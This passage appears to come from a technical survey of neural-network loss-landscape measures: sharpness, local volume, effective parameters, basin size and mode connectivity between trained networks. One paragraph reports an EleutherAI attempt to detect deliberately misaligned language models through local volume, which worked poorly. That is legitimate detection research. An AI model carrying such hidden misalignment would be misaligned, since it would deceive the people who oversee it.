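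Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, reached a more favorable conclusion about flatness with a measure that ignores the overall size of the curvature. For one layer, they divide each eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian by the sum of all the eigenvalues and compute

R = −(1/(1 − α)) · log Σ (λᵢ / tr H)^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. R is the negative of the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided. It is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal and highest when one direction has all the curvature. Scaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so R doesn't change.

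Scaling a single unit can still change R. In the absolute-value network with inputs 1 and −1, the output layer's two eigenvalues are equal, and R is −0.69 for α = 2. After the tenfold rescaling of one unit, one eigenvalue is 100 times the other and R is −0.02, close to its maximum of 0. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues are intrinsic, because a linear change of coordinates can multiply all of them by any positive factor. But if the eigenvalues are all positive, another linear change makes them all equal to 1. In those coordinates, R for a given layer is the same at every minimum, just as every minimum was equally sharp in the Fisher ball.

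For each of six combinations of architecture and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained many networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and optimizers. They calculated the rank correlation of R with the difference between test and training loss. R correlated more strongly and consistently with this difference than all the other measures they tried, including the trace and the Fisher–Rao norm. The result also held for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and for 72 models fine-tuned from the image-and-text model CLIP.

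The comparison favored R, however, because the researchers varied α and plotted the version with the highest correlation. They tuned the step size of the SAM-based measures in the same way, but the trace has no such setting. They also proposed a rule that uses the pattern of eigenvalues to predict whether α should be above or below 1, and it agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. This agreement makes it less likely that the correlations result from the search, but a stricter test would fix α and the layer before looking at the results.

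In the same experiments, however, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, correlated negatively with the generalization gap in all six settings, with coefficients from −0.20 to −0.61. By this measure, sharper networks tended to generalize better. Eigenvalues near zero strongly affect the determinant and are hard to estimate, so the correlation may have little to do with the directions in which the loss rises steeply. Still, the same networks can support or contradict the claim about flat minima, depending on how we summarize their curvature.

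### Comparing the two designs

These studies don't directly contradict each other, because Mason-Williams and colleagues used measures that grow with the size of the curvature, while R depends only on how evenly the curvature is spread. A regularized network could have eigenvalues that are both much larger and more evenly distributed than those of an unregularized one.

The two studies also compared different groups of networks, so both results can be true. Mason-Williams and colleagues added a regularizer and kept everything else fixed, while Zhang and colleagues pooled many training settings and tested whether the ranking by R matched the ranking by generalization gap. Among their unregularized networks, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter ones had smaller gaps, but this pattern disappeared among networks trained with augmentation and SAM. They warn that pooling groups can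 create or reverse a trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Zhang and colleagues added networks with two further kinds of augmentation to one experiment and found that R still correlated with the gap, which partly addresses this concern.

The definition of good generalization also matters, because a network with a small generalization gap can still perform poorly. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased SAM's step size to ten times the usual value, the gap fell to 1.6 percentage points, but only because the networks also did badly on the training data. Their test accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 72.0% for the unregularized networks. They were also the sharpest networks in that series by the Fisher–Rao norm, so greater sharpness accompanied a smaller gap but lower test accuracy. With the smallest step size, the networks were flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularized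 ones.

To decide between the two accounts, researchers could calculate R on networks like those of Mason-Williams and colleagues, with matched starting weights and data order. They would need to fix α and the layer in advance and use the same unaltered images and labels for every measurement. They should also stop the runs at the same training loss, or rescale each network's scores until the losses match, so that a difference in confidence isn't mistaken for a difference in flatness. If flatter networks then had lower test loss both within and across forms of regularization, the case for flatness would be much stronger. If the correlation disappeared once the training losses matched, sharpness had probably been measuring confidence.

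## How the choice changes the size of a basin

Researchers study the size of a minimum's basin as well as its flatness. The size is how much of the parameter space around a network counts as the same model. Researchers study it because training may end in large basins more often than in small ones. But judging sameness by loss, outputs or distance between weights gives different regions around the same network, and these regions can differ enormously in size.

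### Three regions around one network

In the earlier example with input 1 and target 1.5, the one-unit network (1, 1) has a loss of 0.25. The loss is no higher than this when aw is between 1 and 2. This region includes (2, 1), which doubles the output, but not (0.99, 0.99), which lowers it by only 2%.

If we again treat the output as the center of a Gaussian with variance 1, the weights within a KL divergence of 0.005 are those with aw between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights within a distance of 0.1 form a disc with an area of 0.03, and their outputs range from 14% too low to 15% too high.

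The loss and KL regions are bands of infinite area, so we can't use their areas to compare networks. Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid this problem in two ways. First, they keep only the part of the region visible from the trained network, or anchor. A point is in this star-shaped neighborhood only if the loss or KL divergence stays below the tolerance along the whole straight line from the anchor to the point. In the example, the curve aw = 1 bends, so the visible part of the KL band ends near (2.04, 0.44) on one side and (0.44, 2.04) on the other. This part has an area of 0.24 and doesn't contain (10, 0.1), although that network computes the same function as the anchor.

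Some neighborhoods are still infinite after this restriction. In a set of handwritten-digit images, for example, several pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. Instead of using ordinary volume, Scherlis and Belrose therefore define a network's local volume as the probability that random starting weights, drawn from the Gaussian distribution used to begin training, fall inside its neighborhood.

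They mostly use KL divergence rather than loss, for much the same reasons that led Bushnaq and colleagues to the behavioral loss.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that neural networks generalize well because good solutions occupy more of parameter space than bad ones. They tested methods that don't use gradients, such as guessing weights at random until the training loss is low enough. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

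The strongest form of the hypothesis is that training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, so that only the loss and the prior matter. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Within a single basin, gradient descent reduces errors in steep directions exponentially faster than in shallow ones, so the final weights are distributed differently from the posterior.

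They consider a weaker version more plausible, which compares whole regions. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, P the probability that training ends in a region, and μ the probability that random starting weights fall in it. Then

log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(μ(A)/μ(B)) + log(d(A)/d(B)),

where d = P/μ is the factor by which training raises a region's probability. The weaker hypothesis says that the first term on the right is larger than the second. If random weights fall in A 1,000 times as often as in B, and training ends in A 5,000 times as often, then volume accounts for a factor of 1,000 and the training method for a factor of 5.

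### Estimating a local volume

To test any version of the hypothesis, we need to measure volumes in spaces with millions of dimensions. The basic method has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction u from the anchor.
2. Search along it for the distance r(u) at which the loss or KL divergence reaches the tolerance.
3. Repeat for k directions and average the n-th powers of the distances, where n is the number of parameters.

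With ordinary volume, the estimate is

V ≈ (S/n) · (1/k) Σ r(uᵢ)ⁿ,

where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. With the Gaussian measure, we integrate the Gaussian density along each line instead of using r(u)ⁿ.

This estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low. Suppose the neighborhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, 0.1. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary. Nearly every sampled distance is therefore about 0.014, the square root of the harmonic mean of the squared radii. This makes the estimated volume too small by a factor of (0.1/0.014)^1000, or about 850 orders of magnitude. Almost all of the true average comes from a few extremely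 rare directions, which even thousands of samples won't find.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by preconditioning, which means choosing long directions more often and then correcting for it. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, measure the distance r along v, and average (r/|v|)ⁿ. For the ellipsoid, the ideal P stretches u by 10 along the long axes and shrinks it by 10 along the short ones. In the coordinates of u, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 0.1, so every sample gives the exact volume.

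When the cost function is quadratic, the ideal matrix is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose approximate the diagonal of H from the running averages of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam already keeps. In a classifier with 4,810 parameters, diagonal approximations gave much larger volume estimates than plain sampling, but using the full Hessian of the KL divergence made little difference. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions near the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighborhood.

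By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. We can therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound and prefer whichever preconditioner gives the largest result. A preconditioner may suit one network better than another, which can make comparisons between them unfair, so Scherlis and Belrose also report the plain estimates.

### What the estimates found

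For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of randomly drawing a network within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the trained model. Their estimate was one in a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They measured the divergence on 20 text sequences containing 10,926 tokens. This tolerance is strict. At about four bytes per token, it is roughly 0.004 bits per byte, about a thirtieth of the typical difference that Kishino and colleagues found between larger Pythia models trained with different seeds.

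The negative logarithm of a local volume is also a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the neighborhood. For Pythia 31M, it is about 39 bits per parameter. An ordinary file can store the model in 32 bits per parameter, so the figure is a poor absolute measure of the model's complexity. The figure may be this high because the estimated volume is far below the true volume, or because training moved many weights to values that are very unlikely under the Gaussian.

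Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss, but it generalized worse and had a smaller local volume. Its volume was smaller with and without preconditioning, and also when they measured the KL divergence on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

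For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to perform worse on new images. The researchers think the extra term first slowed learning and later caused overfitting.

Local volume also shrank during training. For Pythia, it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. But the Gaussian measure also falls when weights grow. Kishino and colleagues found that weights kept changing after the outputs had nearly stopped changing, so some of the shrinkage may not reflect any change in the function.

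Later experiments by EleutherAI, the same research organization, were less encouraging. Earlier work had linked more layers and larger weights to more complex functions, so EleutherAI expected randomly initialized networks with either property to have smaller local volumes. The measurements didn't show this pattern. In networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), volumes generally fell during training but didn't predict how well a network learned. Networks with ReLU and networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks learned to generalize.

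In 2025, EleutherAI also tried to use local volume to recognize language models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding noise to the activations separated these models from ordinary ones, but adding noise to the weights did so poorly. A second test used a score based on small local volumes to detect anomalous inputs. The score ranked an anomalous input above a normal one only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while several methods based on activations did so about 74% of the time. The group has no plans to continue this research.

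### A conflict over dimension

The local learning coefficient is the exponent with which the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance ε falls. For a network with n parameters, it is n/2 if no direction is free, but measured coefficients for the training loss are lower. When Scherlis and Belrose instead varied the KL tolerance for Pythia 31M, the volume scaled with an exponent consistent with n/2. ConvNeXt gave a similar result for tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats.

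Pythia certainly has free directions, such as those created by the invertible maps in its attention heads.

One of the two explanations Scherlis and Belrose suggest is that the KL divergence has fewer free directions than the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that matching a network's outputs is harder than matching its loss, so the coefficient for their behavioral loss is at least as high as the one for the training loss. Having fewer free directions can explain a higher exponent, but not an exponent of n/2, because the symmetries also leave the KL divergence at zero.

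The other explanation, that the Gaussian measure smoothly cuts off the flat directions, shouldn't account for an exponent of n/2. A cutoff of fixed width doesn't shrink with the tolerance, so a flat direction should still add nothing to the exponent. In the one-unit network, where n/2 is 1, the Gaussian probability of the whole KL band is proportional to ε^(1/2) at small tolerances.

To test the second explanation, Scherlis and Belrose propose replacing the Gaussian integral with a quadratic term in the cost. The result could be hard to interpret if the term is centered on the anchor, because the cost would then rise in every direction. The exponent at small tolerances would be n/2 whether or not the network has free directions.

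The estimator may be responsible. Suppose a quadratic cost depends on only 10 of 1,000 directions. A random direction nearly always has some component along those ten, so the distance to the boundary is proportional to √ε. The estimate averages the thousandth power of this distance and therefore scales as ε^500 at small tolerances, while the true Gaussian probability scales as ε^5. An exponent of n/2 may show only that the cost was roughly quadratic along the sampled lines. Running the estimator on an example like this, where the free directions are known, would test this more directly.

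The star shape can also raise the exponent. As the KL band in the one-unit network gets thinner, a straight line leaves it sooner, so the visible part gets shorter as well as narrower. At small tolerances, the area of the visible part is proportional to ε^(3/4) rather than ε^(1/2).

### Counting effective parameters at a finite tolerance

The learning coefficient is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, so it counts only exact freedom. A trained network usually also has directions that barely affect its outputs. To include these, Bushnaq and colleagues define a coefficient at a finite tolerance,

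λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. They define the effective parameter count as N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where the subscript B means that the region is defined by the behavioral loss.

Their example is a single parameter w with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal when w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the behavior changes at a tolerance of order c⁴. The paper prints this crossover as c^(1/4), which is wrong. Well below the crossover, the quadratic term dominates, w can range between −√ε/c and √ε/c, and the volume is 2√ε/c. The paper's formula has c² in the denominator instead of c. Well above the crossover, the volume is about 2ε^(1/4). Solving for w exactly gives

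λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)),

which falls from 1/2 at very small tolerances to 1/4 at large ones, as the paper correctly states. For c = 0.1, the crossover is near 0.0002:

| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameters, 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |

The printed crossover would be 0.56. Someone who relied on it would expect the coefficient at a tolerance of 0.01 to be close to 1/2, but it is close to 1/4.

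The coefficient measures how a volume changes with the tolerance, not how large the volume is. If, at tolerance ε, one region has volume ε and another has volume 0.0001·√ε, the second has the lower coefficient but is larger only when ε is below 10⁻⁸. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself to compare networks at realistic tolerances.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, count directions differently. They rank the eigenvectors of the behavioral loss's Hessian by how strongly a small step along each one changes the outputs. Starting from a reference point, such as zero or the initial weights, they move toward the trained weights along only the top k of these directions. The behavioral recovery rank is the smallest k for which the resulting network performs within a chosen tolerance.

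In one experiment, "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units learned to imitate a "teacher" with 10. Each extra unit added 21 parameters to the student. It raised the recovery rank by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. Most of the parameters added beyond that width were unnecessary for matching the teacher at moderate tolerances. At stricter tolerances, the rank kept growing with width.

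In handwritten-digit classifiers with 32 to 160 units per layer, the rank also kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Their final accuracies ranged only from 95.3% to 97.1%, but the researchers trained just one network of each width.

Simple pruning methods, which delete individual weights or units without retraining, had to keep more parameters than the recovery rank in both settings. Matveev and colleagues suggest that the redundancy is spread over combinations of weights. In the student networks, recalculating the output weights after each deletion closed much of the gap, so part of the gap arose because the pruning methods did not compensate for what they removed.

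### Local entropy at a fixed distance

Instead of fixing a tolerance and measuring volume, we can fix a distance from the trained weights and ask how much of parameter space at that distance still has a low loss. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure this with a local entropy,

φ(r) = (1/P) · log⟨exp(−βL)⟩,

where P is the number of parameters and L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. The average ⟨·⟩ is over all directions at a distance of r√P from the solution. The constant β, which they set to 100, controls how strongly a low loss counts. Since few directions keep the loss low, they use a sampler that starts with many random directions and gradually shifts them toward those with lower loss.

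They trained small tanh networks to separate two classes of 512 points in a plane and varied how thoroughly the classes were mixed. With more mixing, φ fell more sharply near the solution, but further out it fell slowly and at a similar rate for all the datasets. At r = 1, the sampled low-loss networks classified about 93% of the training points correctly for the least mixed datasets and 60% for the most mixed.

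Tests on small images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Near the solution, φ fell more sharply when the task was to tell 4 from 9 than when it was to tell 0 from 1. It fell more sharply still with random labels, and in that case it rose again over a middle range of distances.

Curvature at the solution can't account for these results, so it can't be used to calculate a basin's size at larger distances. If the Hessian described the loss at every distance, the directions that still had a low loss would increasingly be the flat ones as r grew, and the rate of decline divided by the distance, −φ′(r)/r, could only stay constant or fall. In the experiments it first rose and then fell.

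Local entropy depends on Euclidean distance between weights. The usual symmetries of a tanh network, reordering hidden units and flipping their signs, preserve that distance, so all copies of a network made this way have the same local entropy. In a ReLU network, rescaling a unit can change the local entropy.

### One function, different volumes

Local volume has a similar problem with rescaling. The table uses the one-unit network with a KL tolerance of 0.005 and a standard Gaussian distribution for both weights.

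| Region | Anchor (1, 1) | Anchor (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped KL neighborhood, area | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Star-shaped KL neighborhood, Gaussian probability | 1.1% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Whole KL band, Gaussian probability | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The two anchors compute the same function, but their Gaussian local volumes differ by a factor of about a million. Their ordinary areas are equal only because the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. If a unit has nine incoming weights (counting its bias) and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one multiplies the ordinary volume by 2⁸, or 256.

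The recovery rank has the same weakness, as Matveev and colleagues acknowledge. When the trained weights are (1, 1), the single direction that affects the output leads from zero to those weights, so the rank is 1. When they are (10, 0.1), the corresponding direction leads from zero only to about (0.002, 0.2), where the output is 0.0004 instead of 1.

These measures therefore describe a particular setting of the weights, not the function the network computes. We can still use them to measure how much noise those weights tolerate, but the dependence on the weights is a serious problem if we use local volume to measure the complexity of what the network has learned.

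The measure in the last row of the table avoids the problem by adding up the probability of all weights that give nearly the same outputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses a total of this kind, the prior probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f. A local volume is a lower bound on this total if both use the same tolerance and starting distribution. Reordered copies of a network add little to this total on a logarithmic scale. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings, and 2,568 is negligible next to an exponent of 360 million. Continuous symmetries can matter far more, as the comparison between 1 in 100 million and 1.3% suggests.

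The total still depends on the distribution of starting weights. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculated it for the network f(x) = uvx, which has the same rescaling symmetry. Without a Gaussian distribution, the weights that give any nonzero product uv form infinitely long curves. With a standard Gaussian, a product near 1 is about 3.7 times as likely as one near 2, according to their formula. If the Gaussian is ten times as wide, the ratio is only 1.17, and it approaches 1 as the Gaussian widens further. In linear networks with full weight matrices, a preference for simpler, low-rank functions remains in this limit.

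Mingard and colleagues compared the total prior of a function with how often training finds it. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment on two-class tasks, such as telling odd from even digits, and stopped each run when the network classified every training example correctly. They counted how often training reached each function, which measures the size of that function's basin of attraction. They also estimated the probability that random weights that fit the training data would give the same function.

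The two probabilities correlated strongly across several architectures, datasets and optimizers. The probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude across functions, and the most probable functions tended to be simple and to make few errors on new data. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture, more than the optimizer, explains why such networks generalize. These results support the volume hypothesis more directly than the local volumes do, because they compare volumes with the outcomes of many training runs.

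However, their criterion of sameness is much looser than a KL tolerance. They typically counted two networks as the same function if both assigned the same classes to about 100 test examples, regardless of confidence. They also used Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, to estimate the probabilities under random weights. Their result therefore concerns the predicted classes of small, wide networks on simple tasks, and doesn't show whether training favors language models with larger KL neighborhoods.

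## How the choice changes whether trained networks are connected

Two trained networks can be far apart in parameter space and still lie in one connected region of low loss. Some researchers treat such networks as versions of a single solution. The usual test is the loss barrier, which Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, define as

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)],

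where the maximum is over λ between 0 and 1. This is the largest rise of the loss above the interpolated endpoint losses on the straight line between the networks. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

### A barrier between a function and itself

Swapping the two units of the absolute-value network changes the incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. At a fraction λ of the way along the straight line between these two settings, the network outputs |1 − 2λ|·|x|. At the midpoint, both incoming weights are 0 and the output is zero for every input. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, both with target 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error, then the loss is 0 at both ends and 0.5 at the midpoint. The line therefore has a loss barrier of 0.5, even though the networks at its two ends compute the same function.

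A different path can halve this barrier but can't remove it. On any continuous path between the two settings, the first unit's incoming weight has to pass through 0, where the unit outputs 0 for every input. The other unit responds only to positive or only to negative inputs, so the network outputs 0 on at least one of the two training inputs, and the loss is at least 0.25.

Adding a third, idle unit removes the barrier, because the units can then swap positions without changing the function, as in Farrugia-Roberts's reducible tanh networks. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses the same technique to study barriers over all continuous paths. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, bounded incoming weights, a penalty on outgoing weights, and losses such as cross-entropy. With a single input, four hidden units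 are enough to connect any two settings without exceeding the higher of their penalized losses. With n inputs and m hidden units, the barrier between near-optimal networks shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)). This rate is very slow when n is large. For 784-pixel images, doubling the width reduces this expression by less than 0.1%.

Whether the two absolute-value settings are connected depends on the network's width and on which paths we allow. In the quotient space they are a single point, so no path between them is needed.

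Rescaling can create barriers too. With the loss ½(aw − 1)², the one-unit networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (5.5, 0.55) outputs about 3.0 instead of 1 and has a loss of 2.05.

Having a small barrier isn't transitive either. The networks (2, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) all compute the same function. The barrier between the first and second is 0.008, and so is the barrier between the second and third, but the barrier between the first and third is 0.16.

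### From curved paths to aligned straight lines

In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. One of them, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂ by the curve

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ₂

and trained only the bend θ_m. Each training step picked a random t and adjusted θ_m to lower the loss at that point of the curve. For VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the test error rose to 90% on the straight line, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On the curve it never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as at the endpoints.

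In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when error stays low along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies on data in different random orders. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the error along the line between them stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

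When the copies were split before any training, only the smallest network's copies were connected. For the other networks, the error on the line between the copies' weights rose to the level of guessing. Copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 were connected if they shared the first 3% of training, and copies of ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet dataset were connected if they shared the first 20%. Giving the copies a full training run after the split made no difference for the two CIFAR-10 networks tested. Perhaps the shared training already determines what each unit does, so the copies don't need to be aligned.

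Networks trained from different random weights have no such shared start. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the hidden units removes the barriers between these networks if they are wide enough. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gave methods for finding suitable orderings and showed linear connectivity between large, independently trained models. It noted that Entezari and colleagues had shown this only for a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits. The models still had to be wide, and according to Ito and colleagues, ResNet-20 needed 32 times its usual width.

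Linear networks show how reordering hidden units can connect solutions that are otherwise separate. Suppose the product of two square weight matrices, W₂W₁, has to equal a given invertible matrix. Then W₁ must be invertible, so its determinant can't be zero, and no continuous path of solutions can lead from a positive determinant to a negative one. But swapping two hidden units changes the determinant's sign, moving the network to the other part of the solution set. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that all solutions of such networks are connected up to permutation.

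*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of the conjecture, which are stronger or weaker depending on how the orderings may be chosen. In the weak version, the right ordering for a network can depend on which network we compare it with. For many networks to share one linearly connected region, each would need a single ordering that works with all the others.

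A barrier that remains after alignment doesn't necessarily mean the networks compute different functions. *REPAIR* (2022) found that averaging two networks' weights makes the hidden units' activations vary less across inputs. For example, if two matched units vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, their average has 75% of the variance. The loss of variance grows with depth, until units in the deeper layers barely react to the input. Restoring the original variance in the merged network extended *Git Re-Basin*'s results to networks with other kinds of normalization, or none.

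### Transformers need more than reordering

Theus and colleagues tested whether the richer symmetries of transformers could remove barriers that reordering leaves in place. They used small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2. They compared several ways of aligning independently trained models:

- Activation matching pairs units whose activations are similar.
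- Weight matching brings the weights as close together as possible. It reorders feed-forward units and attention heads, and rotates the residual stream.
- Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and then trains the alignment itself. Each step mixes the two models in roughly equal parts, measures the loss of the mixture, and adjusts the alignment to reduce it.

In every case, the aligned model still computes the same function as before.

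| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the symmetry class. Allowing rotations of the residual stream, rather than only reorderings, removed the barrier between the vision transformers and reduced the one between the language models by about three quarters. The remaining barrier of 0.41 is substantial, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of about 0.66.

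The search method also mattered. Weight matching uses rotations too, but it left much larger barriers than learned matching. Theus and colleagues compared the two alignments and found that learned matching had hardly changed the order of the units and heads, and had mainly made small corrections to the rotation.

A barrier of zero after learned matching shows that a good alignment exists. It is weaker evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the search uses the task's loss and has many free parameters. A rotation in 256 dimensions, the size of these vision transformers' residual stream, has 32,640 of them. Applying the same search to models known to rely on different features would show how far it can lower the barrier between models that work differently.

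Other architectures need their own alignments. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gate sets how much each of several subnetworks, called experts, contributes to the output. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights preserves the function, and so does adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) found linear connectivity across many such models after matching their experts.

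### Small barriers between networks that differ

Ito and colleagues found small barriers between independently trained networks without aligning them. Linear connectivity is usually explained by alignment, which puts units with the same role in the same position so that averaging the weights does little harm. The researchers trained networks at 16 or 32 times their usual width and averaged the weights of independent runs. Accuracy held up well at the midpoint, but the loss did not, because the merged networks had the wrong level of confidence. They corrected this by multiplying all of a network's logits by one number, which doesn't change the predicted classes. They fitted the number on 20% of the test set and calculated the loss on the rest.

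The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three merges. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points, and "reordered" means after weight matching.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy barrier, no alignment | Accuracy barrier, reordered | Calibrated loss barrier, no alignment | Calibrated loss barrier, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16× width | MNIST (digits) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
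| Fully connected, 16× width | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, 16× width | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, 32× width | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The second and fourth unaligned pairs would narrowly fail Frankle and colleagues' 2-point limit. Still, these barriers are far smaller than those on ordinary straight lines, and reordering the units increased three of the four on average.

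Ito and colleagues explain the result with a formula for each layer. If f_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, then in sufficiently wide networks, approximately,

f_ℓ(x; λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θ_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θ_B).

We can derive this by ignoring biases and assuming the formula holds for layer ℓ − 1. The merged network multiplies that layer's output by λW_A + (1 − λ)W_B. This gives λ^ℓ times what network A would compute, (1 − λ)^ℓ times what network B would compute, and two cross terms in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. The cross terms vanish if each network's weights give zero output on the directions that the other network uses. If the two networks also use different units, ReLU acts on their contributions separately, and the formula holds for layer ℓ too.

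The absolute-value function gives an exact example. Networks A and B each have four hidden units. A computes |x| with its first two units and B with its last two, and all other weights are zero. Averaging the two networks' weights halves every nonzero weight, so each pair of units contributes ¼|x| and the output is ½|x|, as the formula predicts for two layers.

At the last layer, the formula makes the merged network's logits a weighted sum of the original networks' logits. Apart from the overall scale, the merged network is therefore an ensemble, a combination of several models' outputs. An ensemble can work well when its members disagree. Suppose network A's score for the right class leads by 3, 3 and −1 on three inputs, where a negative lead means a wrong answer, and network B's leads are 3, −1 and 3. Each network gets two answers right, and they disagree on the last two inputs. The network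 at the midpoint gets all three right, and no network on the line gets fewer than two right, so the two networks are perfectly connected as measured by the accuracy barrier.

Two of Ito and colleagues' experiments support the ensemble explanation. As the networks got wider, the merged network's logits came to point in nearly the same direction as the average of the original networks' logits. Shuffling one network's units at random before merging also reduced accuracy only slightly, and it would have reduced it much more if merging depended on matching units.

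The effect depends on how the networks were trained. Most of the experiments used a strong weight decay of 0.003, which favors weight matrices that use few directions. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the formula failed in deeper layers and large barriers returned.

### Large barriers between networks that agree

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports the opposite combination. Konda trained 50 small transformers to decide whether an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) has rank 0 or 1, which roughly means whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. Each model was given 128 numbers that describe the curve. On average, two models agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%.

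Part of this agreement follows from accuracy. Each model was right about 99.1% of the time, so the two could disagree on at most about 1.8% of curves. They disagreed on 0.8%, so they shared a little over half of their mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would share almost none.

Konda then interpolated between the weights of all 1,225 pairs and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line between them. The barriers averaged 0.556 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. For the worst pair, some interpolated network was right on only 11% of curves, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

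However, Konda did not align the models first, and says that the architecture's symmetries would be expected to produce large barriers. The result therefore resembles that of the swapped absolute-value network. It shows that barriers between raw weights are a poor measure of functional difference, but does not show whether these models would remain separated after alignment. Repeating the measurements with learned matching would help answer that.

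### What a low-loss path shows about the functions along it

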